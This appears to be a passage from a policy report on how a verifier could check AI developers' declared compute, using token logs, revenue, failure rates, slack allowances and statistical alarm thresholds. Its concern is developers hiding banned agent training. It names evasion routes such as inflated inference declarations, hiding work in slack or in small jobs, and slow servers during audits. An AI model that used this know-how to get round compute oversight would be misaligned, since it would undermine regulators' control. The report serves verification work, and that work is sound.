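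## Checking declared inference against revenue, tokens and prices

Training produces a model that a verifier can examine, but inference leaves little behind except logs. A developer that wanted to hide training could therefore declare more inference than it ran. But customers pay for much of a developer's inference, often by the token. This lets a verifier estimate the chip-hours used for paid inference from the number of tokens processed and, separately, from revenue. These estimates use different records, and a false declaration would have to agree with both.

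### From tokens to chips

Serving a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what pretraining takes, because the model doesn't change:

H100s needed = tokens × 2 × active parameters ÷ (peak operations per H100 in the period × utilisation)

A hypothetical developer serves 100 trillion tokens in a 30-day month with a model that has 100 billion active parameters. This takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the developer needs about 154,000 H100s at 5% utilisation, 77,000 at 10% and 26,000 at 30%. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is about 128,000 H100s, or about one and a half times the largest hidden programme in the 2–5% range.

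The rule for inference, like the one for training, leaves out the computation for attention. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rule accounts for only about 70% of the time the rack spends on arithmetic for an 8,000-token prompt.

### Why serving efficiency varies

A chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast it can read them. When it writes the answer, memory is the limit, as in rollouts. For Kimi K2.6, the rack takes about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch the model's parameters for each new token, whether it is writing for 100 users or for 800. Serving many requests together (*batching*) therefore produces far more tokens from the same chips. Epoch AI calculates that the gains stop at about 870 simultaneous requests when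 prompts have 8,000 tokens, but at only 130 when they have 25,000.

Large batches make each user wait longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. A rack produced 48,929 tokens per second when handling 1,536 simultaneous requests, and 804 when handling five. But with five requests, each user got 161 tokens per second instead of 32, and an answer usually began within 0.2 seconds instead of nine. A developer that sells fast answers could therefore honestly use many times more chip time per token than one that sells slow ones. Both kinds of service exist, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. He said in an interview reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* that Anthropic charges much more for a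 fast mode of its coding agent and that OpenAI has a priority queue.

The length of requests matters too. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write if they all served Kimi K2.6. The last two columns below follow from its figures:

| Tokens read and written per request | Written per second | Read and written per second | Utilisation by the simple rule |
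|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion | 27% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion | 24% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion | 10% |

From the first row to the last, the number of written tokens falls 40-fold, but the total falls less than threefold. A verifier should therefore count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Utilisation here is relative to the chips' 4-bit peak.

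Counting every token that a model reads can also overstate computation, because of *caching*. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step, and the developer can save the intermediate results for the earlier part instead of recomputing them. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate inference traffic, and its benchmark of such sessions reuses more than 95% of the input. At 95%, a 25,000-token prompt contains only 1,250 new tokens. If the model writes 1,000 more, it computes 2,250 tokens while the log contains 26,000. Applying the simple rule to the whole log would give almost 12 times too many operations. The overstatement of chip time is smaller, because the chip must still read the saved results from memory, but it could easily be large enough to hide a training programme. A declaration should list new input, cached input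 and output separately.

Other causes of variation have little to do with the requests. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that this raises output 1.6- to 2-fold. Traffic also varies over the day. Anthropic has lowered customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times, but chips bought for the busiest hour will still be used less at night. Agents may also spend time waiting for their tools. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Edinburgh and Imperial College, measures this wait separately from the model's computing time.

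Because so many factors matter, a purely theoretical estimate can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's theoretical model overestimated the measured speed of Kimi K2.5 fivefold on average, although it was more accurate at high loads. After fitting the model to 111 runs, Epoch AI estimated that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

An auditor with access to the developer's servers could avoid most of this theory by replaying a sample of real requests at the usual batch sizes and counting the tokens per chip-hour. The auditor wouldn't need to know the number of active parameters, which many developers keep secret. But a developer with something to hide would benefit from slow servers during the test, so the auditor should also compare the response times with those customers normally get.

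### Published token volumes

Few developers publish enough data for outsiders to try the token method. Google claimed in 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, which Epoch AI thinks very likely includes both input and output. That is about 3.1 quadrillion tokens a month, or 31 times the volume in the invented example. Serving them at 10% utilisation would take 2.4 million H100s if the model had 100 billion active parameters, but only 240,000 if it had 10 billion. Many of Google's tokens are in search summaries, which may come from small models. Without a breakdown by model, outsiders can't tell from the total whether a declaration is plausible.

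Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about four times Google's volume. Both figures were growing about tenfold a year as of May 2026, so the current ones are probably several times larger.

Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic's filing doesn't give token volumes, revenue per token or cost per token. A common definition of a token would help investors, but a verifier would also need each developer's own count, because models divide text into tokens differently and the compute depends on how many of those tokens the model processes.

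### From revenue to chips

The revenue estimate starts with what customers paid and removes everything that didn't pay for chips:

chip-hours for customers = (revenue × (1 − gross margin) × compute's share of the cost of sales + compute for free users recorded elsewhere) ÷ cost per chip-hour

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, which is the direct cost of serving customers. In an invented example, a developer earns $6 billion in a 90-day quarter at a gross margin of 60%. Compute makes up 80% of the cost of sales, and no compute for free users has to be added. The developer therefore spent $1.92 billion on compute for customers, which pays for 444,000 H100e at $2 per H100e-hour. The estimate rises to 556,000 H100e if the margin is 50% and falls to 333,000 if it is 70%. An error of ten percentage points in the margin thus changes the estimate by 111,000 H100e,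 more than the largest hidden programme needs.

Outsiders can read price lists, but they can't work out the margin or the amount of compute from a price alone. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps half the price as gross margin while Kimi's developer sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6. A verifier also can't estimate tokens well from revenue without knowing which models customers chose. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Including the input required, that buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

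Prices also change at a different rate from costs. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of a given model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about 52% a year, although this estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks are used to measure quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens.

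The small decline in list prices could mislead a verifier. Suppose a developer halves the compute it needs per token but cuts its price by only 10%. If compute used to cost 40% of revenue, it now costs 22%, and a verifier who still assumed 40% would overestimate the developer's inference chip-hours by 80%.

Large customers may pay less than the list price, and an auditor would have to read their contracts to find the discount. Subscription revenue doesn't track use, because a subscriber who asks one question a month pays the same as one who uses the full allowance. Free users pay nothing but still use chips. A company might record the compute for free users as marketing instead of a cost of sales, and a verifier who missed this would suspect a developer with a popular free product of hiding something.

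### Anthropic's split of its compute bill

Anthropic's filing is the best public test of the revenue method so far. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.286 billion. According to Downing, most of the $8.9 billion compute bill went to research and development and, by the filing's estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

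A third of the bill is just under $3 billion, or 18% of revenue. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for at most about 343,000 H100e throughout the half-year. A verifier who knew the size of the fleet could estimate the number of chips without a price, by taking a third of the fleet, assuming that a chip-hour cost the same for research as for customers.

An outsider without the filing would have had trouble getting this close. In July, Patel put Anthropic's gross margin above 70%, according to 张's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*. A verifier who took 70% as the exact margin and treated all direct costs as compute would have estimated that serving customers cost $4.9 billion. The extra $1.9 billion would have justified another 219,000 H100e, two and a half times the largest hidden programme. Dividing revenue by the whole compute bill is worse. The research firm Sacra warns that this ratio includes spending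 on more than customers' requests and doesn't establish a gross margin.

The filing's split also depends on how Anthropic divides shared costs. In an invented example, a developer reserves 100,000 H100e for customers, who use them 60% of the time, and researchers use them for the rest. Allocating costs by reservation would count all 100,000 as inference, while allocating them by use would count 60,000. Both methods are reasonable, but the difference of 40,000 is as large as a hidden programme. An auditor would need to know which method the company used, how it treated idle hours, and whether "customers" included free users. Idle hours matter at Anthropic because its recorded cloud costs have mostly covered available capacity, whether or not anyone used it.

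The relation between revenue and compute has also changed very quickly:

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

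*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of about $0.70 per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025. A verifier who applied that ratio two quarters later would have expected $11.6 billion of revenue to require almost $17 billion of compute, three times the real bill. Dina reports that compute then rose from 48% to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. The increase could have looked like undeclared work, but the higher price of short-term compute is an ordinary explanation that an auditor could check against invoices.

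Less is public about OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors describes OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through press reports and show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. About 81% of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. An auditor could therefore check most of OpenAI's direct costs for that year against Microsoft's invoices, after separating compute from any other charges.

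### Conversion rates go out of date

Even a carefully measured conversion rate soon becomes too generous. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of computing power could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent traffic as the year before. H100-equivalents miss part of this improvement because they measure only arithmetic. Li's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares chips by their arithmetic, their memory and the connections between them.

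If the same improvement applied to the invented token example, the developer that needed 77,000 H100e one year would need fewer than 44,000 the next. A verifier who used the old rate would overestimate the developer's needs by more than 33,000 H100e, almost enough for the smallest programme in the 2–5% range. At that pace, the rate changes by about 15% each quarter, so a verifier would have to remeasure it at least quarterly.

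The change could be much larger for some deployments. Patel says that, in the best configuration, Nvidia's Blackwell chips serve models about 30 times faster than the Hopper generation, whereas a Blackwell counts as only about 2.5 H100e. The benefit depends on how well a model suits the chip. Patel also says that DeepSeek designed its models around Hopper chips and they run poorly on Google's TPUs, while Anthropic's models suit TPUs better. A verifier would need a separate rate for each important pairing of model and chip.

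Patel also says that the cost of inference at equal quality falls about 60-fold a year, while Zhu's quality-adjusted prices only halve each year. The gap may be so large partly because Patel measures costs in the best configurations and Zhu measures what sellers charge. To correct a balance, an auditor who knows which model processed each token needs only how much that model's chip time has changed. Neither rate gives this correction, because both compare different models of similar quality.

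### When the declaration and the estimates disagree

The most informative mismatch is a declaration far above what both tokens and revenue can explain. Suppose a developer declares 300,000 H100e for customer inference, but its token logs and measured speeds account for at most 210,000, and its revenue accounts for at most 230,000 even with an unusually low margin. At least 70,000 H100e then need another explanation, which is enough for most programmes in the 2–5% range. A smaller exaggeration would be harder to find. If the estimates were uncertain by 20%, the developer could add 60,000 H100e to its declaration without standing out.

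Several innocent causes also push the estimates below the developer's real use:

| Innocent cause | Token estimate | Revenue estimate | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers want faster answers | Too low | About right if they pay for the speed | Batch sizes and response times |
| Engineers haven't yet tuned the software for a new model | Too low | Too low if the price anticipates later savings | Tokens per chip-hour each week |
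| Free use grows | About right if logs include it | Too low | Tokens by type of account |
| The developer offers large discounts | About right | Too low | Contracts and invoices |
| Subscribers have longer conversations | Too low if it uses the old average | Too low | Request lengths |
| Traffic has sharper peaks | Too low | Too low if it uses an old margin | Hourly traffic |

If only the revenue estimate is low, discounts or free users are a likely cause. If the token estimate is low too, the verifier should first check how efficiently the chips ran, since the tokens and payments could both be genuine. Chip time per token should fall as engineers tune the software for a new model, so a gap that stayed constant for months would be harder to explain by inefficiency.

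A declaration can also be too small. If customers received more tokens than the declared chips could have produced, other chips must have produced the rest. Those chips might belong to a partner that runs the developer's models under contract or to an undeclared cluster. Double-counted tokens or cached input in the log could also create an apparent excess, so the verifier should rule those out before searching for an undeclared data center.

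Neither estimate covers a developer's internal inference, which needs its own line in the declaration. If the developer recorded rollouts as customer traffic, the token total might look right, but no customer would have paid for those tokens.

### What large customers' records would add

A developer controls its own token logs, so an auditor would want records that the developer doesn't control, such as those that large customers may keep of their own usage. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If all those tokens had come from the model in the invented example, serving them would have taken about 46,000 H100s at 10% utilisation. An auditor could therefore use a single customer's records to check an amount of compute as large as a hidden programme.

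Large developers can have enough big customers for an auditor to sample. Tully reports that Anthropic has 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025. An auditor could choose customers at random, in proportion to the tokens the developer said they used, and ask for their usage records and invoices. As with re-running samples of training, about 60 random choices would probably expose a declaration in which 5% of the tokens were fictitious. Where customers bought through a cloud company's marketplace, that company could provide a third set of records.

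The dates of invoices and logs have to match closely because customers' use changes fast. SemiAnalysis, which has 90 employees, was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025 and $11 million a year by the following July, according to 张. Patel said its spending fell for a week after one new Claude model came out, then jumped. A new model might need 25,000 tokens for a task that took an older one 100,000, but the staff soon found more work for it. An auditor who compared one month's invoices with another month's logs could easily find a false discrepancy.

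A customer could also be a shell company that the developer set up to confirm false figures, so the auditor should check who owns it and where it got the money to pay. Customers' records don't cover free users. They show which model a customer ordered, but not the model's size or which chips ran it. The records can confirm that the tokens were real, but the auditor would still need a measured speed per chip to convert them into chip-hours.

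## Allowing for idle chips, spares, failed runs and research

An honest developer's declared training and inference won't add up to its whole fleet, because machines break, jobs crash and some chips wait for work. The verifier has to accept some of this lost time as slack. On a fleet of 1.74 million H100e, the size Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, each percentage point of slack is 17,400 H100e. An allowance two points too high could cover the smallest programme in the 2–5% range.

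The right allowance depends on how the verifier counted the declared work. If the developer declares the hours for which each job held its chips, those hours already include crashes and repeated steps. If the verifier calculates the hours from operations and utilisation, some of this time may be missing. But the 18% utilisation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* already includes the slow periods after restarts, so a verifier who used it and then added time for them would count those hours twice.

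### Spares, faults and restarts

Training jobs need spare machines because a single failure can stop every chip in the job. The share kept as spares varies widely. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four standby machines for a job on 1,024, or 0.4%. The cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) had three spares among 63 machines, almost 5%. Beam's developer, Reflection AI, held back eight of the 72 GPUs in each rack, or 11%. For the fleet of 1.74 million H100e, these shares would be 7,000 to 193,000 H100e.

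Spares often do other work while they wait. Beam's spares ran lower-priority jobs, and *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster reliability, also assumes that spare servers run other jobs. Those hours count as use and belong in the declaration. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes machines that generate rollouts and also serve as standbys for the machines that update the model. Under a ban on agent training, a "spare" of this kind could be doing most of the banned work.

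An auditor should also count physical chips rather than entries in a list. *Firepool* (2026) describes how LinkedIn's system for keeping GPUs ready puts up to three standby slots on a GPU that is already running a job.

The usual reference for fault rates used to be Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. With eight chips to a server, that is about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer rate from Meta of 2.3, for a job on about 32,000 GPUs that lost 3–5% of its training time. For 100,000 GPUs, it projects a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery, which would leave only 44% of the time for training. The paper's new method restarts only the affected part of the job and raises this to 80%. A company reporting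 honestly could therefore lose anywhere from 3% to 56% of its training time to faults, depending on the size of the job and the software.

Most broken machines return to service quickly. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports 21 faults in three months on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s. Restarting the machine fixed ten, but three needed replacement parts from the vendor, which took days to weeks. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing vendor repair. If every such repair took two weeks, about 1–2% of the machines would be out of service at any time.

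After a crash, a job goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. In Lablup's study, 23 crashes each erased about an hour of progress, or just under 2% of all training hours in total, and reloading took another half an hour. Beam's pretraining recovered 103 times in 22 days. Only 77% of that time went to steps that contributed to the final model. The cluster spent 1.7 of the remaining five days on other work, so an auditor who accepted the whole 23% as downtime would have missed 250,000 GPU-hours of use.

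Engineers may repeat steps even when nothing has broken. Deliberate restarts to change code or data made up 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted, and engineers sometimes go back a few steps to check that new code gives the same results.

### Scheduling gaps, demand peaks and new racks

Chips also sit idle between jobs, especially when a large job has to wait for enough machines to become free. These gaps can be small. Jobs that used 60 machines occupied Lablup's cluster 96.6% of the time. Chips can also sit idle while they are reserved. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) found that 2.8% of reserved GPU time on a Princeton University cluster in 2024 went to jobs that never used the GPU. Most of that time was in jobs longer than eight hours. A company that pays for its chips would probably notice such jobs sooner.

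Capacity for demand peaks is harder to size from public data. The think tank interface's figure of 30–40% utilisation for shared clusters is only a rough guide, because it also reflects other kinds of idleness. In an invented example, a developer keeps 200,000 H100e for customers, who need all of them at the busiest hour and 60% on average. An average of 80,000 H100e is therefore unused, close to the largest programme in the 2–5% range. These servers are already set up to generate text, so they could produce rollouts at night with little preparation. The allowance should therefore be based on hourly traffic rather than a yearly average.

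New racks need testing before they can do useful work, and this is separate from the delay between delivery and operation. Of the 21 faults on the Japanese cluster, 13 came in its first month of full operation, and the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) also describes high failure rates early on. If a fleet grew by 10% a month and each rack spent two weeks in testing, more than 4% of the chips would be under test at any time. Stress tests keep chips busy, so an auditor can't tell them from other work using power readings. The auditor could instead record when each rack enters testing and ask about any that stay too long.

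### Abandoned runs

Konishi and colleagues found that jobs marked "failed" used 0.3% of the GPU time, while jobs marked "cancelled" used 73.5%. The people running the jobs usually set a generous maximum length for a run, watched its progress, and stopped it once the model had learned enough or the run no longer seemed worthwhile. Many cancelled jobs could therefore have produced what they wanted, so the 73.5% is not a measure of wasted time.

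Saved checkpoints are better evidence of a failed run than its cancellation, because they show that the run took place and what it was training. An auditor who treated cancellation as evidence that the compute was lost would accept almost any claim. The auditor should also check whether any later model started from the checkpoints, because that would mean the developer didn't really abandon the run.

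### Why research is the hardest allowance

The allowance for research needs to be much larger than the others, since final training runs take only a minority of research compute. Research workloads also change quickly. On the Japanese cluster, large jobs dominated from mid-January, but medium-sized ones became more common from mid-February as the team moved from pretraining to fine-tuning. Wan and colleagues show a training job on 1,000 GPUs that restarted often enough to make 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers changed the training method. A project approval written in January may therefore be a poor guide to how the chips are being used in March.

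The purpose of an experiment can be unclear even to the people who run it. Suppose a researcher tests a method for identifying which of 200 steps led a model to succeed. The method might improve a theorem-proving program, which the rule permits, or an agent, which it forbids. The trial may need only a few hundred GPU-hours, so it hardly affects the balance, but it could greatly reduce the compute a later hidden programme needs. Casper and colleagues consider some ambiguity inevitable when basic research later contributes to a model, because a company's research projects are never completely isolated from one another.

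An auditor can't settle the question from ordinary job logs. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined 500,000 jobs in a scheduler's database, which recorded utilisation and how each job ended but not which model it ran. Only 903 jobs were recognisable as using vLLM, a common program for inference. Dean and Larsen propose that each research entry name its owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. It would also identify any AI agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. Now that agents launch experiments, these links would let an auditor trace thousands of small jobs back to one project.

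Large jobs are the obvious place to start, since 3.3% of jobs on the Japanese cluster used 73% of the GPU time. But jobs on four machines or fewer used 4.6%, about the share a hidden programme might need, and a developer could split its work into such jobs to avoid attention. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic about detecting this, given realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can see.

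### What goes wrong with a fixed percentage

Real losses can fall quickly, so a fixed allowance for slack, such as 15% for every developer, would save the verifier all this work but could soon be too large. Before the last fifth of Beam's pretraining, engineers installed fixes that reduced lost time from 27% to 8%. If the allowance had stayed at 27%, the developer could have used 19% of the job's hours, equal to more than 1,100 of its 6,144 GPUs, without explaining them.

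An allowance set as a fixed percentage also grows with the fleet. If a fleet triples while the compute needed to run a hidden agent stays the same, an allowance that was once too small to hide the agent may become large enough. A developer with unusually unreliable equipment would exceed the allowance without doing anything wrong.

### Comparing the remedies

The alternative is to ask for evidence of each loss:

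| Claimed loss | Developer's records | What to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Spares | Scheduler's list of standby machines | Power used by each server |
| Faults and repairs | Fault tickets, repair returns | Vendor's list of serial numbers received |
| Restarts | Job logs, checkpoint times | Steps that appear twice in the training record |
| Scheduling gaps | Queue and allocation logs | Size of the jobs waiting at the time |
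| Demand peaks | Hourly traffic for each model | Power use at quiet hours |
| New racks | Delivery notes, test results | Date of the first ordinary job |
| Abandoned runs | Checkpoints, reason for stopping | Starting points of later models |
| Research | Project approvals, code, datasets | Interviews with the researchers |

The comparison is necessary because logs can be misleading even when nobody has falsified them. Lablup's operators kept suspect machines out of large training jobs by assigning small jobs to them, so the scheduler's records showed quarantined machines as busy.

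Capping each category takes less work than checking every loss. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting a safety research allocation at about 5%, low enough that regulators could tolerate all of it going to capabilities. That test is too strict for slack, because all the caps together would have to stay below 2% of the fleet, and spares alone can exceed that. A cap is more useful as a threshold above which the developer has to produce evidence.

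Comparing similar clusters can help set the caps, but published figures are not always measured the same way. Effective training time reached 97% at ByteDance and 99% for BlueLM, against 77% for Beam, but Beam's figure counts time when the cluster did other work. Fault rates per 1,000 servers for the same chip seem a fairer comparison than the percentage of time lost. Comparing a cluster with its earlier months would also reveal any category that kept growing after the equipment had stabilized.

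Random spot checks work best when the auditor draws them only from the slack. Suppose slack is 15% of the fleet's hours, and a hidden programme within it uses 2% of the fleet's hours. The programme then makes up about 13% of the slack, so 21 random checks have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Checking across the whole fleet would take about 150 checks to reach the same chance. The developer has to commit to its records before the auditor chooses what to check, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes. Each check also needs evidence of what the chip was doing at the time.

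Requiring idle chips to be visibly idle would supply much of that evidence. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) defines a machine as idle if its GPU utilisation stays below 5% for 30 minutes. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that the usual utilisation reading can show 100% when only one of a chip's 108 processing units is active, which makes it a crude measure of work. This sensitivity helps in detecting idleness, because even a small continuous job would raise the reading. The operator controls the software that takes these readings, so a power meter on the server is a useful second source.

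Spares can be visibly idle and still respond quickly. ByteDance's standby machines test themselves and then go into a low-power sleep until a job needs them. In the company's tests, keeping such standbys ready made recovery up to 10.9 times faster. Visible idleness looks like the best of the remedies for spares, scheduling gaps and quiet hours, because any chip that isn't visibly idle or out for repair would need a named job. It doesn't help with research, where the chips are busy and the uncertainty is about what they are doing.

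The auditor could check research by sampling projects. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the auditor drew 30 projects in the same way from all research, a hidden programme that used 3–8% of research compute would have a 60–92% chance of being in the sample. Splitting the programme into smaller projects wouldn't lower that chance, but each piece might look harmless to the auditor.

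### What checking costs the developer

ByteDance's system identified more than 38,000 explicit failures in three months, so nobody could investigate each one by hand. Smaller operators may lack good records. Konishi and colleagues had to reconstruct their fault history partly from Slack messages with imprecise times. An auditor should give developers time to set up automatic logging before treating a missing ticket as suspicious.

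Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Project approvals and code would show an auditor what a company plans to build next, and *OmniPilot* avoids reading job scripts for privacy reasons. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information and hinder innovation, and they recommend technology that protects secrets during checks. Auditors could also inspect sampled projects on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions.

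Strict limits on abandoned runs could make research worse, because they would give researchers a reason to let hopeless runs finish. It would be better to ask developers for a short explanation of large cancelled runs, without limiting their number.

Casper and colleagues would exempt safety research from regulatory totals only with a rigorous justification, because companies can present ordinary capabilities work as safety work. AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find the two very hard to separate, so it would require companies to publish the code and results. A company would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research, since its competitors would benefit too. But it might keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The proposal therefore allows approved redactions.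 It would raise the allocation for safety research from 5% to perhaps 25% only if the work produced safety progress without too much progress in capabilities.

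## Drawing up the balance and judging a gap

A verifier calculates the gap by subtracting estimates of declared work and slack from estimated supply. Interpreting the gap is harder, because the verifier has to know how large a gap ordinary error could produce and how large a hidden programme would have to be to stand out from that error.

### From errors to an alarm threshold

The calculation starts with the typical size of the error in each estimate, measured by the *standard deviation* (σ). If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds are smaller than 1σ and about 95% are smaller than 2σ.

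Independent errors partly offset one another, because some push the residual up while others push it down. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

σ of the residual = √(supply error² + research error² + inference error² + slack error²)

Errors of 3 and 4 therefore combine to 5 instead of 7. The largest error dominates the result. For example, errors of 10 and 2 combine to 10.2.

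The next step is to decide how often to accept a false alarm. If the residual follows a bell curve, an alarm set at 1.645σ will wrongly flag 5% of honest balances by chance. *SNIF* (2010), a proposal for finding undeclared nuclear reactors by their neutrinos, also sets its threshold from the false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate.

A diversion (compute used for undeclared work) of exactly 1.645σ would escape half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To be caught 95% of the time, it has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ:

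smallest diversion reliably caught = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

A 5% false-alarm rate may be too high. A verifier who draws up quarterly balances for five honest developers makes 20 a year and has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in that year. Lowering the rate to 1% raises the threshold to 2.33σ and the smallest diversion the verifier can reliably catch to about 4σ.

If cheating is rare, most alarms could be false even with a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 developers are cheating on a scale that the balance detects 95% of the time. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag 19 of the cheaters and 49 of the 980 honest developers, so only 28% of the alarms would be real.

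### What the public record can detect

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains how the group calculates its 90% intervals for developers' fleets. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the fleet, and repeats this many times. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. Epoch AI acknowledges that some inputs involve guesswork.

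On a bell curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645σ on each side of the middle. Its full width is therefore 3.29σ, the same as the smallest diversion that a verifier could reliably catch. The last two columns below apply this to Epoch AI's intervals for December 2025, and assume that the verifier knows exactly how the developer used its chips:

| Developer | 90% interval (million H100e) | σ as a share of the fleet | Smallest diversion reliably caught |
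|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.25–2.19 | 16% | 54% of the fleet |
| Google DeepMind | 1.01–2.55 | 30% | 97% |
| Anthropic | 0.84–1.72 | 22% | 74% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.61–1.64 | 31% | More than the whole fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55–0.70 | 7% | 24% |

OpenAI could have used about half its chips for something it didn't declare, and a verifier with only public data might still have attributed the gap to error. Declared use is uncertain too, which makes the problem worse. The intervals also describe the fleet on one day, but a balance covers a period in which the fleet may have grown substantially.

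The bell curve is also a poor fit for some of these estimates. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly different figure for SpaceXAI than the announcement does: 635,000 H100e, with an interval of 587,000–787,000. Using those figures would raise the 24% to 31%. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because Epoch AI saw a one-in-three chance that part of a second cluster at Colossus 2, with 278,000 H100e in total, was already running. Those chips were either running or not, so a dated delivery or commissioning record would resolve the uncertainty better than averaging.

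SpaceXAI's interval would be just as narrow if the company had a secret third site, since the models have no input for deliberate concealment.

### A worked balance

In an invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 H100e for a year. The verifier draws up the balance once from commercial records and once from the developer's logs and meters. For simplicity, the central estimates are the same both times, and only the errors differ:

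| | Estimate (H100e) | Error with commercial records | Error with logs and meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 1,000,000 | 5% = 50,000 | 1% = 10,000 |
| Declared research and training | 450,000 | 5% = 22,500 | 1% = 4,500 |
| Declared inference | 400,000 | 15% = 60,000 | 2% = 8,000 |
| Accepted slack | 90,000 | 25% = 22,500 | 5% = 4,500 |
| **Residual** | **60,000** | **σ = 84,000** | **σ = 14,000** |

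With commercial records, the gap of 60,000 H100e is only 0.7σ, and an honest developer would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The alarm threshold is 139,000 H100e, and the smallest diversion it reliably catches is 277,000 H100e, or 28% of the fleet.

With logs and meters, the threshold falls to about 24,000 H100e, and the same gap exceeds 4σ. The smallest diversion that can be reliably detected is 47,000 H100e, or 4.7% of the fleet.

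A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 0.8% of this fleet's year at 40% utilisation, and a whole programme, with its experiments, about 3.5–8%. The chance that each would set off the alarm is:

| Hidden work | Share of the fleet | Commercial records | Logs and meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| One run of 10^26 FLOP | 0.8% | 6% | 14% |
| Programme with few experiments | 3.5% | 11% | 79% |
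| Programme with many experiments | 8% | 24% | Almost 100% |

Commercial records are barely better than chance at detecting a single run. Logs and meters would detect most whole programmes but would usually miss a developer that needed only the final run.

The size of each error also shows where more auditing would help most. With commercial records, inference accounts for about half of the sum of the squared errors. Halving the inference error would lower σ to 66,000, while eliminating the supply error would lower it only to 68,000. A verifier in this position should therefore measure the developer's serving efficiency before paying for a better chip count.

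The errors in the last column may be too low. Dean and Larsen put the error for an audited disclosure at about 6%. An error of that size in research alone would roughly double the smallest diversion that could be reliably caught, to 10% of the fleet.

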